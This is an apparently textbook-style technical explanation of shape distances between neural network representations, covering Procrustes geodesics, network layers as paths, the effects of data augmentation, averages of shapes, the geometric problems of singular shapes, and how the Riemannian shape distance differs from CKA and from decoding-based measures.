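Mathematicians call the shortest path between two points of a curved space a geodesic. On a sphere, geodesics are arcs of great circles, such as the equator. To find the geodesic between two shapes, we align their pre-shapes and then follow the great circle that joins them on the pre-shape sphere. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two pre-shapes, Q is the best orthogonal transformation and θ is the distance, the shape at a fraction t of the way is

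γ(t) = [ sin((1 − t)θ) Z₁ + sin(tθ) Z₂Q ] / sin θ

In the four-input example, where X is a square and Y an elongated diamond, θ is 18.4 degrees. Halfway along the path, two of the points are about 0.574 from the center and the other two about 0.413. The ratio of these distances is 1.39, compared with 1 for X and 2 for Y. Averaging the aligned coordinates gives the same proportions but a slightly smaller cloud, of size 0.987, because a straight line between two points on a sphere passes inside it.

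We have to align the clouds before averaging them. Without the quarter turn that matches Y to X, the arms of the halfway cloud meet at about 71 degrees, even though they meet at right angles in both X and Y.

One alignment is enough for the whole path between two shapes. In *Geodesic analysis in Kendall's shape space with epidemiological applications*, Nava-Yazdani, Hege and colleagues (2019) split every small movement of a pre-shape into a vertical part, which only turns the cloud, and a horizontal part, which changes its shape. After the best alignment, the great circle starts horizontal and stays horizontal, so none of its length comes from turning the cloud.

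Anatomists use such paths to describe growth. Pereira and colleagues fitted a geodesic to the skulls of rats aged 7 to 150 days, with eight landmarks on each skull, and extended it backwards to estimate skull shape at 4.5 days.

### Directions and displacements

The direction in which a path leaves Z₁ is

V = (θ / sin θ) (Z₂Q − cos θ Z₁)

The subtraction removes the part of Z₂Q that points along Z₁, and the factor in front gives V the length θ. In the example, V lengthens the arms of inputs 1 and 2 and shortens those of inputs 3 and 4 at the same rate.

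Two paths from the same shape, with starting directions V₁ and V₂, form an angle φ given by

cos φ = ⟨V₁, V₂⟩ / (‖V₁‖ ‖V₂‖)

Suppose a second change to the square X tilts its four arms toward each other but keeps them equally long. This path leaves X at 90 degrees to the path toward Y, because the path toward Y moves each point along its arm, while tilting moves each point sideways. A path toward a diamond elongated in the other direction leaves X at 180 degrees to the path toward Y.

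The displacement of a landmark is the matching row of Z₁ − Z₂Q. Its length is 0.132 for inputs 1 and 2, whose landmarks move outward on the way from X to Y, and 0.184 for inputs 3 and 4, whose landmarks move inward. The four squared lengths add up to 0.103, the squared partial Procrustes distance, so each one measures how much its input contributes to the difference between the two networks.

### A network's layers as a path

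In an earlier paper, *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) used this geometry to treat each layer's responses to a set of images as a point, and the whole network as a path toward the desired output. That output is a table with one row per image, containing a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

The experiments used two families of image classifiers, ResNets and VGGs, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each design was trained with five random seeds, and 1,000 test images served as inputs. Each block in a ResNet adds something to the previous block's output and counted as one step. The main distance was the arccosine of CKA. A rotation-only shape distance, calculated on 100 principal components, gave broadly the same trends.

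They measured the length of each step and the angle it formed with the previous step, where 180 degrees means the path continues straight. They also split each step into progress along the geodesic to the correct answers and sideways deviation from it.

All the designs took similar paths on CIFAR-10, while networks trained on another image collection, TinyImageNet, diverged from those paths after the first few layers. Training made the steps longer. Deeper networks took shorter steps on average, though a few were about as long as those in shallow networks. Most of the progress toward the correct answers came in the last few layers.

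Lange and colleagues expected training to straighten the paths. Instead, most of the angles were just above 90 degrees after training, and the turns became sharper in shallow, wide networks. Such a path is much longer than the distance between its ends. In flat space, for example, sixteen equal steps at right angles to one another end only four step lengths from the start.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but this doesn't explain why the turns were gentler before training. Lange and colleagues suggest that the networks may be taking short paths by some other measure, that they may be inefficient, or that a single layer may have too few parameters to move straight toward the answers. Wider networks deviated less, which supports the explanation about parameters. The first explanation is hard to rule out because neither distance measures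 how complex the computation between layers is.

### How data augmentation moves a network

In May 2026, He and colleagues studied paths between networks instead of between layers. Each point was a separately trained network, and successive points differed in one training setting, the strength of data augmentation. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated, cropped or noisy ones, so that the network learns to handle these changes.

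They trained image classifiers of four designs on CIFAR-10, then ran the same 10,000 unaltered test photographs through each network. The distances therefore reflect how augmentation changed the networks' responses to ordinary images.

Alignment can be necessary even for networks that start from the same random weights and differ only slightly in training, though their neurons might be expected to stay matched. In one experiment, He and colleagues compared the second layers of ResNet-18 networks that shared a seed but had different amounts of noise added to their training images. With alignment, the distances placed the networks along a smooth curve in order of noise level. When the noise covered only a square patch, the networks formed an orderly surface arranged by patch size and noise strength. Both patterns disappeared without alignment.

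For a more quantitative test, He and colleagues aligned every network to the one trained without augmentation, then used regression on the aligned coordinates to predict the setting of a network left out of the fit. The regression predicted noise level and patch size well. Similar orderly patterns appeared for cropping, rotation and other alterations, and in networks fine-tuned on ImageNet.

#### Larger than a change of seed?

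To judge the size of these movements, He and colleagues measured the average distance between networks trained from the same seed with and without augmentation. They compared it with the average distance between networks trained from different seeds with the same augmentation. They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using three seeds and noise patches 12 or 24 pixels wide.

The averages were similar when the noise was weak. They separated at a noise strength of about 0.2, and above that, augmentation moved a network farther than a new seed did. Even weak augmentation therefore changes a network about as much as retraining it from different random weights. He and colleagues cite earlier findings that tiny disturbances early in training can lead to a different solution.

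#### Different directions

He and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 with eight kinds of augmentation at four strengths each and measured the angles between the resulting paths, which all start at the network trained without augmentation. The average angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so they suggest that the smaller angles could reflect a real similarity between the augmentations.

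That baseline assumes independent directions, but all these paths start from the same network. If augmentation only sent each network to a different solution, as a new seed would, the starting network and any two others would form a roughly equilateral triangle. The angles of an equilateral triangle are 60 degrees in flat space but larger in a curved space like this one. They are at least 66 degrees if the networks are 45 degrees apart, and at least 78 if they are 75 degrees apart. Angles between 60 and 81 degrees could therefore arise without any similarity between the augmentations. Networks trained with new seeds instead of augmentation would provide a better baseline.

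The differences among the angles are more informative. Related kinds of augmentation tended to cluster to some extent, and pairs of augmentations with larger angles gained more from ensembling, which means averaging the class probabilities of several networks. He and colleagues measured the gain for each pair by combining the networks trained with either augmentation and subtracting the members' average accuracy from the ensemble's. The result fits the idea that networks complement each other better when their inner activity differs in more varied ways. But eight augmentations give only 28 pairs, many of which share an augmentation, and some augmentations may be stronger than others, which could increase both the angle and the gain.

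#### Which images move most?

He and colleagues also examined the displacements of individual images after training with 3% of the images turned gray. A few images moved much more or much less than the rest. In the second layer, those that moved most seemed to share simple visual features, such as bright background colors and diagonal edges. In the last hidden layer, the displacements were concentrated in fewer directions, but the images that moved most had nothing obvious in common. These patterns were judged by eye, and such weak augmentation may move images partly as a new random seed would.

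The study covers only image classifiers, standard augmentations and networks that had finished training, and its distances depend on one fixed set of photographs. Reducing the wide layers may also have altered the distances and angles.

### Average shapes

An average of several networks also requires alignment, but rotating them all onto one chosen network would favor that network. Gower's generalized Procrustes analysis instead rotates every cloud onto the common average, which it finds by repetition:

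1. Center the clouds, add columns of zeros to the narrower ones and, if size should not count, rescale them all to size 1.
2. Make a first guess at the average, such as the mean of all the clouds.
3. Rotate each cloud onto the current average.
4. Replace the average with the mean of the rotated clouds.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average barely changes.

Step 3 finds the best rotations for a given average, and step 4 finds the best average for given rotations, so neither step can increase the sum of squared distances between the clouds and the average. The procedure therefore converges, but Saha, He and Khosla (2026) note in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* that it reaches only a local minimum, so a different first guess may lead to a different average.

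A Fréchet mean is a point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to a set of shapes. When the distance is the angle θ, the vectors from the mean to the shapes sum to zero, and Nava-Yazdani and colleagues find the mean by solving that equation. The partial and full Procrustes distances generally give different means because they grow more slowly than θ, which gives distant shapes less weight. *On the meaning of mean shape* (2010) shows that, when the shapes are close together, the partial Procrustes mean lies about a quarter of the way from the θ mean to the full Procrustes mean.

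#### A shared coordinate system

An average also gives many networks common coordinates. Aligning every pair among 20 networks takes 190 rotations, whereas aligning each network to the average takes 20, and a new network needs only one more. The drawback is that each network's rotation must be the same for comparisons with all the other networks.

*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) finds that generalized Procrustes analysis gives a more consistent reference than separate pairwise maps. But it does worse at retrieval (finding the same input in another network's responses) than an extension of CCA that maximizes agreement directly.

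The benefit can also depend on the layer. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) builds a shared space for five models from their final layers only. In the middle half of their depth, maps fitted to each pair of models retrieved the right input 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 26% to 40% for the shared space.

### Inputs on which networks agree

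Once the networks share coordinates, researchers can measure how well they agree on each input. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, from April 2026, does this for four large vision transformers. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, DINOv2 to learn from images without labels, and CLIP to match images with captions. The fourth was a version of CLIP trained further on labeled images.

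The inputs were 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. After generalized Procrustes analysis, an image's dispersion was the average distance between the four networks' responses to it and the common average. The study then tested whether agreement between vision and language models is also higher for images with low dispersion. It compared each vision model's responses to the images with 12 language models' responses to the captions, using a local variant of CKA that considers only each input's ten nearest neighbors.

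Agreement was up to twice as high for the lowest-dispersion images as for random or high-dispersion ones. Removing the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised agreement for every pair of vision and language models, and removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it.

Dispersion is partly a property of the images. Dispersion calculated from three of the vision models predicted how far the fourth would deviate from their average, with correlations of 0.21 for DINOv2, 0.26 for the retrained CLIP, 0.33 for MAE and 0.43 for CLIP. These correlations are modest, and even the highest accounts for only 18% of the variance. CLIP's may be the highest partly because the other three models included the retrained CLIP. Dispersion is also an absolute distance, so an image can score low simply because every network places it near the center of its cloud.

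Saha and colleagues avoid the last problem by scoring each image by the cosine similarity between the networks' aligned responses. They fit the rotations on one set of inputs and test them on another. When they tested 21 vision models on 5,000 new images, one model's response to an image was closest to another model's response to the same image between 64% and 87% of the time. Chance would be 0.02%. For language models tested on 300 new texts, the range was 55% to 97%.

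Retrieval succeeds whenever the right image is closer than the others, even if the clouds don't coincide. The correlation between the vision models' aligned coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53, so much of the difference between the clouds remains even when rotation removes enough of it to identify an image.

Networks agreed on much the same images whether they were convolutional networks or transformers, small or large. Networks with random weights gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern comes from training. Images with high agreement tended to be clear, typical examples of their class, while those with low agreement were often cluttered or ambiguous. Agreement was also higher when more models gave an image the same label. However, Saha and colleagues found no statistically significant link between agreement and how easily people remember, name or recognize an image.

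### Where the geometry is delicate

Kendall's shape space has irregular points once landmarks have three or more coordinates. If all the landmarks of a three-dimensional object lie on one line, rotating the object around that line changes nothing, so fewer rotations than usual produce a new pre-shape. *Parallel Transport on Kendall Shape Spaces* (2021) states that in N dimensions, the irregular points are the landmark clouds of rank N − 2 or less, which extend in at least two fewer directions than there are coordinates. *Inference on 3D Procrustes means* (2010) states that the curvature in some directions grows without limit near these points.

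Anatomists can mostly ignore such shapes. *Smoothing splines on Riemannian manifolds, with applications to 3D shape space* (2018) notes that they are rare and that a shortest path between two regular shapes never passes through one. But they are common in neural networks. With 500 inputs, every layer with more than 500 neurons is irregular, since its centered responses span at most 499 dimensions. Any layer padded with two or more silent neurons is also irregular. The table of correct answers that Lange and colleagues used as a destination is irregular too, since it spans 9 dimensions of a 100-dimensional space.

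The best alignment of such shapes can be partly arbitrary, so there may be several shortest paths between them. This can happen even with two neurons when reflections are allowed, as in these two layers, F and G.

| Input | F, neuron 1 | F, neuron 2 | G, neuron 1 | G, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
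| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The table of overlaps has singular values 2 and 0, and the distance is 60 degrees. Reversing the sign of G's second neuron leaves the overlap unchanged, so both alignments are equally good. But they give different halfway shapes: inputs 3 and 5 coincide under one alignment, and inputs 3 and 6 coincide under the other. Adding a silent neuron to each layer makes infinitely many halfway shapes possible. Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but when some singular values are close to zero, a small change in the responses can greatly change the halfway shape.

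F and G also have more than one average, since each halfway shape has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them. In *Dense uniqueness and dense nonuniqueness of Fréchet means*, Huckemann and Lytchak (2026) proved that for any population with a single average in Kendall's rotation-only space, there is some further shape that can be added with an arbitrarily small weight to produce more than one average. For example, if 99% of a population is one equilateral triangle and 1% is its mirror image, every triangle at a distance of 0.9 degrees from the more common triangle is an equally good average.

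The tied averages in this example are close together, and Huckemann and Lytchak prove that they always are when the added weight is small enough. They also cite an earlier theorem that a random sample from a smooth distribution on a smooth space has a single average with probability 1. The practical danger is greatest when networks are widely scattered, because distant averages may then fit almost equally well. The usual error estimates also depend on the average being unique. *A Lower Bound for Estimating Fréchet Means* (2024) gives a central limit theorem for Procrustes averages that assumes a single average and regular shapes.

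Pereira and colleagues note a different problem with averages that keep size, which can remain biased even with unlimited data. Suppose a layer's only neuron doesn't respond to either of two inputs, but noise makes the measured responses (1, −1) half the time and (−1, 1) the other half. Alignment flips one set to match the other, so the average response has size √2, when the true size is zero.

Many analyses also replace the curved space with a flat one around a reference shape. Nava-Yazdani and colleagues warn that this works only if the shapes lie close to a flat subspace, which widely spread data often don't. For example, on the sphere of triangles, two triangles can lie at the same distance from the equilateral one in perpendicular directions. If that distance is 10 degrees, the flat approximation puts them 14.1 degrees apart instead of 14.0. At 30 degrees it gives 42.4 instead of 37.8,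 and at 45 degrees it gives 63.6 instead of 45. The regression that predicted augmentation strength relies on such an approximation, so its accuracy on nearby networks may not carry over to networks much farther from the reference.

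## How does shape distance differ from centered kernel alignment?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is among the most widely used measures for comparing neural networks, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). CKA and the Riemannian shape distance both ignore position, overall size, rotation and reflection. CKA is 1 exactly when the shape distance is zero, and 0 exactly when the shape distance is 90 degrees. Between those extremes, the two measures can differ a lot and may give different answers about which of two networks is more like a third.

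### The two formulas

For centered matrices X and Y, the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance, or shape cosine for short, is

cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

and CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The star marks the nuclear norm, and all other norms are Frobenius norms. The kernel matrices K_X and K_Y are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, so its numerator should be the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Moving the last Yᵀ to the front gives Tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is ‖XᵀY‖².

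Williams and colleagues point out that the shape cosine adds up the singular values of XᵀY and divides by the sizes of the clouds, while CKA adds up the squares of those singular values and divides by the sizes of the kernel matrices.

CKA uses squared terms, so it is on a different scale from the shape cosine. If each layer has a single neuron and the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5, the shape cosine is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

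### Two routes to the same number

Shape distances align neurons, while CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs. Harvey and colleagues proved that the shape distances can also be calculated from those tables, without any alignment. The calculation uses the Bures distance, which is defined by

B² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F

F = Tr √(√K_X K_Y √K_X)

The square root of a kernel matrix K is the positive semidefinite matrix that gives K when multiplied by itself. Physicists call F the fidelity and use it to measure how hard it is to tell two quantum states apart. Dividing F by √(Tr K_X Tr K_Y) gives the normalized Bures similarity.

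The Bures distance between the kernel matrices equals the Procrustes distance between X and Y, and the normalized Bures similarity equals the shape cosine. The proof uses eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged.

1. Tr K_X is the sum of the squared lengths of X's rows, which is ‖X‖². The first two terms of B² therefore match those of the squared Procrustes distance, and only F = ‖XᵀY‖∗ remains to be proved.
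2. The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX, which is XᵀK_YX.
3. Suppose XᵀK_YX stretches a vector v by a nonzero factor λ. Multiplying both sides of XᵀK_YXv = λv by X gives K_XK_Y(Xv) = λ(Xv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of K_XK_Y.
4. In the same way, multiplying by √K_X shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of √K_X K_Y √K_X is an eigenvalue of K_XK_Y. Comparing ranks rules out any extra ones, so all three matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues.
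5. The square roots of these eigenvalues add up to ‖XᵀY‖∗ by step 2, and to F by definition.

In the earlier example of a square X and an elongated diamond Y, the shared eigenvalues are 16 and 4. Their square roots add up to 6, the same overlap that the best rotation gave.

The theorem holds because all matrices X that produce the same kernel matrix K_X are rotated or reflected copies of one another. By Uhlmann's theorem from quantum theory, the fidelity is the largest overlap between any cloud that fits K_X and any cloud that fits K_Y. Searching through those clouds is the same as searching for the best orthogonal transformation.

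The theorem implies that the Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, even between layers of different widths, because mathematicians had already shown that the Bures distance does. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) relies on this extension to unequal widths when it trains a small network to imitate a larger one. The theorem also means that, with 500 inputs and 32,768 neurons, a program can compute the distance from two 500 × 500 kernel matrices instead of a matrix with more than a billion entries.

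Working with kernel matrices also helps with very wide layers. The kernel matrix for M inputs is M × M however many neurons there are, whereas a rotation in infinitely many dimensions is hard to picture. If the neurons are a random sample from a larger population, the kernel matrix divided by the number of neurons converges as the sample grows. The Procrustes distance, rescaled to match, therefore converges too.

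### Flat and curved geometry

CKA and the shape cosine can both be calculated from K_X and K_Y, but they measure the distance between them differently. Harvey and colleagues rewrite them as

CKA = 1 − ½ ‖K_X/‖K_X‖ − K_Y/‖K_Y‖‖²

cos θ = 1 − ½ B²(K_X/Tr K_X, K_Y/Tr K_Y)

CKA treats each kernel matrix as a list of M² numbers and takes the straight-line distance between the lists. But most such lists are not kernel matrices, because the diagonal of a kernel matrix holds each input's squared distance from the center, and its eigenvalues cannot be negative.

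A straight line can therefore leave the set of possible kernel matrices. In the four-input example, input 1 has a squared distance of 4 from the center in Y and 1 in X. Extending the line from K_Y to K_X by half its length beyond K_X gives a value of −0.5, but a squared distance can't be negative. Harvey and colleagues note that such extrapolation occurs when researchers optimize CKA by gradient descent, and that paths in the Bures geometry avoid the problem. They don't claim that the Bures geometry is better in general, and the two geometries agree on which sequences of kernel matrices converge.

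Every point on the straight line between two kernel matrices is a valid kernel matrix, but the line passes through different layers from the Procrustes path. The CKA midpoint, the average of K_X and K_Y, is the kernel matrix of a layer that contains all the neurons of both networks, each divided by √2. At the Procrustes midpoint, each neuron is the average of a neuron in X and its aligned counterpart in Y. If both networks have 512 neurons, the CKA midpoint may need 1,024 dimensions, while the Procrustes midpoint never needs more than 512.

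### What squaring does

The difference between the measures is easiest to see when two layers have the same principal components, meaning the same patterns of response over the inputs, and differ only in the components' strengths, which are the singular values of X and Y. The shape cosine is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists of singular values, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists of their squares. CCA does not depend on the strengths.

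The square and the diamond are such a pair. The square spreads equally in both directions, while the diamond spreads twice as far in one direction as in the other.

| Measure | Lists compared | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0° | 1 |
| Shape cosine | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 18.4° | 0.949 |
| CKA | (1, 1) and (4, 1) | 31.0° | 0.857 |

Partial whitening gives a result between those in the first two rows. CKA gives the lowest similarity here because squaring turns a ratio of 2 into a ratio of 4.

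Squaring can also hide a difference. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. The large component has a variance of 10² = 100, and the hundred small ones together also have a variance of 100. Deleting the small ones therefore removes half of the layer's variance. Comparing the original with what remains gives

cos θ = (10 × 10) / (√200 × 10) ≈ 0.707

CKA = (100 × 100) / (√10,100 × 100) ≈ 0.995

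Losing the hundred small components produces a shape distance of 45 degrees but barely changes CKA. In the shape cosine, each small component counts for a hundredth as much as the large one. In CKA it counts for a ten-thousandth as much, so all hundred together add up to only 1% of the large one. Mean CCA is 1 if averaged over the single component that both layers have, but about 0.01 if averaged over all 101.

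CKA is lower than the shape cosine for the square and the diamond but higher after the deletion, so neither measure is always stricter.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule that a component's influence on the shape cosine grows with its variance, while its influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. They also showed the effect by starting from random noise and gradually adjusting it to raise its similarity to a target. One target, based on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, had two components of unequal variance. When they maximized a score based on the Riemannian shape distance, the noise took on the lower-variance component fairly early, but when they maximized CKA, it did so only after the score was already high. With targets whose two components had about the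 same variance, both measures captured both components. Ding and colleagues found that CKA was similarly insensitive to small components when they tested it on language models.

#### Opposite rankings

Squaring can also change which of two networks is closer to a third, so it matters even to a researcher who only needs that ranking. For example, we can use the layer with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 as the reference and compare it with two altered versions.

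| Change to the reference layer | Shape cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hundred small components | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| Halve the large component, from 10 to 5 | 0.949 | 0.961 |

By shape distance, the second version is much closer to the reference. By CKA, the first is closer.

Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a task in which monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of a stimulus, then compared the networks with recordings from two regions of the monkeys' brains. The measures they tried, including CKA and the shape distance, differed on which networks were most similar to the brain data.

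#### Does a high score on one guarantee a high score on the other?

Cloos and colleagues also optimized pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores were possible. On the dataset they tested, high similarity by shape distance always came with high CKA, but CKA could be high when similarity by shape distance was not.

The first half of that finding does not hold for every spectrum. Suppose one layer has 100 singular values of 1, and a second layer has the same components except that one singular value is 4. The shape cosine is 0.960, but CKA is only 0.610. The strong component has 16 times the variance of any other in its layer, so it contributes 256 to the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's kernel matrix, more than the other 99 combined. This pattern is less likely in data with a few strong components, such as many brain recordings, because both clouds already have a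 strong component.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit, but how close it must be depends on the layer. In the deletion example, the best Procrustes fit missed half the variance even though CKA was 0.995.

### How far apart can the scores be?

Harvey and colleagues derived limits on the gap from the ranks of the kernel matrices. The rank r of a kernel matrix is the number of dimensions that the centered cloud occupies. For any matrix, the nuclear norm is at least as large as the Frobenius norm and at most √r times as large. Applying this to XᵀY and to both kernel matrices gives

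CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ cos² θ ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA

In the deletion example, the ranks are 101 and 1. The lower limit is 0.995/√101, or about 0.099, and the upper limit is 0.995, so the actual cos² θ of 0.5 is well within the limits. If both ranks are 1, as with the two single neurons, the limits are equal and cos² θ equals CKA.

These limits are very loose for the layers of real networks. If both layers have rank 500 and CKA is 0.9, the shape cosine can be anywhere between 0.04 and 1.

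A second result in the same paper is tighter and doesn't involve the ranks. It replaces each kernel matrix with its square root before calculating CKA, which undoes the squaring of the spectrum. If C is the resulting score, then

1 − cos θ ≤ 1 − C ≤ √(1 − cos² θ)

If the shape cosine is 0.9, for example, C is between 0.56 and 0.9. When the two layers have the same principal components, C equals the shape cosine, as in the square and diamond example (0.949) and the deletion example (0.707). Most of the difference between the measures therefore comes from the squaring, and the rest comes from how they treat principal components that differ between the layers.

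Harvey and colleagues simulated pairs of 10 × 10 kernel matrices, one of rank 1 and the other of rank 5, to see how much CKA and the shape cosine typically differ. The two scores often differed by a factor of two or three, and the team concluded that we should not expect them to behave alike in practice.

The conclusion is sound, but the simulation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. When K_X has rank 1, XᵀY has only one singular value, and the formulas reduce to

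cos² θ = CKA × ‖K_Y‖ / Tr K_Y

For a matrix of rank 5, the last factor lies between 1/√5 and 1, so if CKA is 0.1, the shape cosine must be between 0.21 and 0.32. The difference in scale produces a two- to threefold gap by itself, and comparing CKA with cos² θ would remove much of it. The simulation also does not cover pairs of clouds that both occupy hundreds of dimensions, as most layers do. The reversed rankings above are a better reason not to substitute one measure for the other, since no change of scale can remove them.

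### The arccosine of CKA

CKA is a similarity score, and 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality for the same reason that 1 − cos θ can. Williams and colleagues showed that the arccosine of CKA is a metric, because it is the angle between two kernel matrices.

The arccosine of CKA also has shortest paths and directions, because kernel matrices scaled to norm 1 lie on a sphere, where the formulas for great circles apply. Lange and colleagues tried several metrics when they studied networks as paths, and they used this angle as their main distance because its results were the easiest to interpret.

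The arccosine of CKA avoids a difficulty of shape space. The earlier layers F and G had two equally good alignments, which gave two different halfway shapes. The arccosine of CKA also puts F and G 60 degrees apart, but their kernel matrices have only one halfway point because they don't need to be aligned first.

Unlike Procrustes alignment, CKA doesn't provide a map from one network's neurons to the other's. Procrustes alignment produces this map, the matrix Q, along with the distance, and researchers can reuse it. For example, McCann used Q to transfer an autoencoder from one training run to another. A CKA score of 0.95 might be evidence that such a transfer would work, but CKA doesn't provide the matrix needed to do it.

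Centered kernel alignment compares kernel matrices, which record only relations between inputs. It doesn't align the representations themselves, so it doesn't give a displacement for each input. If one photograph moves, its inner products with many other photographs change, so their rows in the kernel matrix change even if those photographs didn't move. Researchers can still list the inputs whose relations changed most, but they can't tell as directly which inputs moved.

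### The case for CKA

CKA's clearest advantage is that it takes less computation than the shape distance. Suppose a survey compares 2,000 networks on 1,000 inputs, and their layers have more than 1,000 neurons. The program calculates each network's kernel matrix once. For each pair, CKA then only needs to multiply matching entries and add the results, which takes about a million multiplications. The shape distance needs a matrix decomposition for each pair, which takes about a billion operations because the work grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Across almost two million pairs, CKA needs roughly 2 trillion operations and the shape distance roughly 2 quadrillion.

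The saving is much smaller for narrow layers. With 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, most of the computation goes into XᵀY, which both measures need if the program uses neuron-by-neuron matrices. Those are the better choice here because the kernel matrices would have 100 million entries each.

CKA's wide use is also an advantage, because a new score can be compared with many published ones. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) lists applications to language models, speech models and text models trained with images. The small components that CKA gives little weight to may be mostly noise, in which case downweighting them helps. CKA was also among the best measures at separating model families in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

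The flat geometry behind CKA also helps when we need coordinates for many networks. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) skip CKA's division by size and study the straight-line distance between the kernel matrices, after dividing each matrix by its network's number of neurons. Harvey and others had shown that this distance equals the average difference between signals decoded from the two networks over random tasks.

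The centered kernel distance is a straight-line distance, so a standard calculation gives the networks exact coordinates in flat space. Researchers can use these coordinates for regression or clustering without distorting the distances. For the Procrustes distance and the arccosine of CKA, they generally have to use approximate coordinates, such as the 20-dimensional ones that Williams and colleagues used. A drawback is that the centered kernel distance, unlike CKA, depends on the overall size of the responses. Xiong and colleagues recommend using several measures together and don't present the centered kernel distance as better than the others.

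Once a program has the singular values of XᵀY, it can compute both CKA and the shape cosine with little extra work. The sum of the singular values is the numerator of the shape cosine, and the sum of their squares is the numerator of CKA. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports both scores when it compares models that turn scientific articles into vectors, with a correction to CKA for small samples. It also rescales each article's vector to length 1 before centering, so neither score fully ignores position. Adding the same offset to all the original vectors changes their directions, and therefore the shape of the point cloud.

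## Does a small distance mean that two networks carry the same usable information?

A small shape distance means that two networks carry the same usable information only in a limited sense. It guarantees that simple readouts of the two networks are close for the inputs tested, but not that both networks support a particular task equally well or compute their answers in the same way.

### Reading a target from the activations

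A researcher can use linear decoding to test whether a layer distinguishes animals from vehicles. The researcher gives each photograph a target value, such as 1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle, and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that reproduces it. If X is the centered representation matrix and w is the list of weights, the readout Xw should be close to the list of targets z. A later layer or brain region can easily compute a weighted sum, so any information a linear decoder finds is readily available to the rest of the system.

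Researchers usually penalize large weights. Ridge regression, for example, minimizes

(1/M) ‖z − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty gives a reason to ignore rotations but not stretches, which the earlier defense of the invariances lacked. If we squeeze one direction to a tenth of its spread, its weight must be ten times larger to give the same readout, and the penalty on that weight becomes 100 times larger. Undoing a rotation leaves the penalty unchanged, because the weights Qᵀw give the same readout from XQ as w gives from X, and they have the same total size as w. Undoing a constant offset also leaves it unchanged if the decoder can add a constant. Overall size is a partial exception, because doubling the activations leaves the accuracy unchanged only if we also multiply λ by four.

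### CKA, CCA and GULP as averages over tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, fit a decoder to each of two networks for the same target and compare the readouts. Their weights maximize

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ [ (a/M) ‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖² ]

The first term rewards agreement with the target, a penalizes strong output, and b penalizes large weights. Setting a = 1 gives ordinary regression if b = 0 and ridge regression if b = λ. The best readout is K_X z, where K_X is now a version of the kernel matrix that depends on the penalties:

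K_X = (1/M) X (aXᵀX/M + bI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

The agreement between two networks on one target z is the inner product of their readouts, zᵀK_X K_Y z. If the targets are random, with variance 1 for each input and no correlation between inputs, the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_Y), the sum of the products of matching entries of K_X and K_Y. If a = 0, K_X is proportional to XXᵀ, and dividing the average agreement by the typical sizes of the readouts gives exactly CKA.

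Other penalties give other known measures. Penalizing only the output gives the average squared correlation from CCA. Using both penalties gives the GULP distance, which Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) designed for comparing predictions. The squared GULP distance is the average squared difference between the two networks' ridge regression readouts.

The measures differ in how strongly a readout reproduces each part of the target. If a principal component of the layer has variance v, the readout multiplies the matching part of the target by v/(av + b).

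| Measure | a | b | Multiplier for variance 100 | Multiplier for variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| GULP with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| CCA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An accurate decoder would have multipliers close to 1. The readouts behind CKA are optimal only under a penalty that doesn't include prediction error. They weight each neuron in proportion to its covariance with the target. CKA therefore describes a rather crude decoder that relies heavily on the directions that vary most.

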